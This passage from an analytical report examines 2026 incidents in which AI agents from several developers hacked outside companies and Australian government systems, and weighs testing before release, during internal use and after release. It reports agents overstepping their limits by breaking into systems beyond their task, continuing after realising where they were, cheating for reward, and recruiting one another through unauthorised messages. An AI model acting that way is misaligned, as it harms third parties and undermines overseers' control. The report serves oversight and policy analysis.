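Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a reasonable explanation of how the attacks started, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out where it really was. Anthropic also cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better, even though the newest model involved was the only one to stop.

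Quick disclosure matters to other testers, as the dates show. Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. UK AISI began testing Mythos 5, with internet access, on 25 July. It is unclear whether Anthropic warned the institute before publishing. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had already shown that cyber tests could have effects outside the test environment.

#### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

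Less is known about the incidents at Meta and Google, both listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, again during testing by Irregular. When several developers use the same contractor, one kind of configuration fault can affect all of them.

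Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. KTVU doesn't report when Google found out, so the delay of about four months could be due to slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

The Australian incident differs from the others because the agent's task, researching government spending on healthcare, had nothing to do with hacking. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that on 18 June the agent logged into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and then got into three more government systems when it had trouble finding information. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a report by Live Science, adds that the portal holds only aggregated statistics and is separate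 from individual patients' claims. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident.

If that account is right, the case weakens the argument that these agents attacked outsiders only because someone had asked them to hack. This agent was doing an ordinary research task and worked around an obstacle, roughly as GPT-6.1 Astra did in the tests that stopped its release.

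### Why a test just before release comes too late

Testing before public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's third incident also involved a model for internal research. Testing that starts when a company schedules a launch excludes such models, even though they can have the same abilities as released models and fewer safeguards.

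The behaviour can also develop long before a launch. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more often over the course of a training run that contributed to its internal model. Agents sometimes received high rewards after cheating, so the training may have taught them to cheat again. Someone reading samples from the run each week could have seen the rates rise. By the time a snapshot was finished, the model had spent weeks connected to OpenAI's systems.

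A test of the finished product might even have been reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. A low rate in that configuration would be good for customers, but it would not show what the same model would do in a research cluster without those protections.

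GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception. OpenAI released it on 9 July, one day after agents set up the new message board, so it had been through pre-release testing. In those tests, Sol sometimes went beyond what users intended, but the results did not clearly indicate what hundreds of agents might do once they could share discoveries.

The tests caused most of the harm. In the Hugging Face case and those at Anthropic, Google and Meta, a company exposed outsiders to harm while testing how well its model could hack. Running these tests earlier would have protected people only if the companies had also contained and monitored them properly.

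### What the cases leave out

These cases can't give a detection rate for pre-release testing because companies rarely publish how many faults the tests caught. Developers find and correct many faults during training without announcing them, so a count of public cases makes testing look worse than it is.

The count of misses is also too low. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Others may remain undiscovered because the victims didn't notice or couldn't identify the attacker. In September, for example, the research organisation Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

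Some of the apparent surge in incidents in the summer of 2026 came from people looking harder. Anthropic's incidents had begun in April and Google's in May, but both became public only after the attack on Hugging Face drew attention to the problem. The cluster of disclosures therefore does not prove that models suddenly became more dangerous that summer. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would make later comparisons more reliable.

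The published counts can't be used to rank the companies because they don't share a denominator. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those probably had no open route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 700 joined the attack. That is roughly 1% to 3%, but the agents were recruiting and instructing one another, so their failures were far from independent. The brief public accounts of the Meta, Google and Medicare cases give no total.

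The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the cyber tests lacked the safeguards that the released versions have. Their behaviour therefore exaggerates the risk from those versions, but not the risk from testing or internal research, where the safeguards were off.

### Before release, during internal use or after it

Amodei has proposed that governments require commercial models to be tested by public agencies or organisations they license. It makes sense to test before launch because a launch can expose millions of people to a fault at once, and the company can still decide whether to release the model. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad result before launch can protect every prospective user. If a model's weights are to be public, this may also be the last chance to withhold a faulty model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

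The incidents of 2026 are a better reason to start testing earlier. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he also wants stronger risk assessments that cover models used inside the companies. A company can do this only if it checks a model before giving it wide access to internal systems.

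Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is mainly meant to slow down AI systems that help to build their successors, but testers could use the time. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Two weeks would be enough to repeat many known tests, but probably not to investigate unexpected behaviour. UK AISI took almost three months to publish its analysis of Mythos 5.

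Testing internal models would be expensive for governments, because a developer may produce many snapshots it never releases. The institutes could reasonably concentrate on models about to receive internet access, credentials or responsibility for training other models. Developers would also need to tell the institutes that these models exist, and the present focus on launches does not guarantee that they will.

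After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made the case for monitoring models after release, accepting that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtler problems. No practical set of tests can match the number and variety of conversations that customers have in a day. Monitoring is also the only one of the three approaches that could catch a fault caused by a new use of an old model. However, someone has usually encountered the fault before the company sees it. OpenAI could deal with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version within days, but it could not undo an attack on another company's servers that way.

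OpenAI has extended monitoring to earlier stages and now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever Astra-class models use tools at all. On the public evidence, this change would have been the most likely to limit the damage in July 2026, provided that staff acted on the alerts. Monitoring doesn't depend on anyone predicting the right test, but it requires access to a company's internal systems, which government testers generally don't have.
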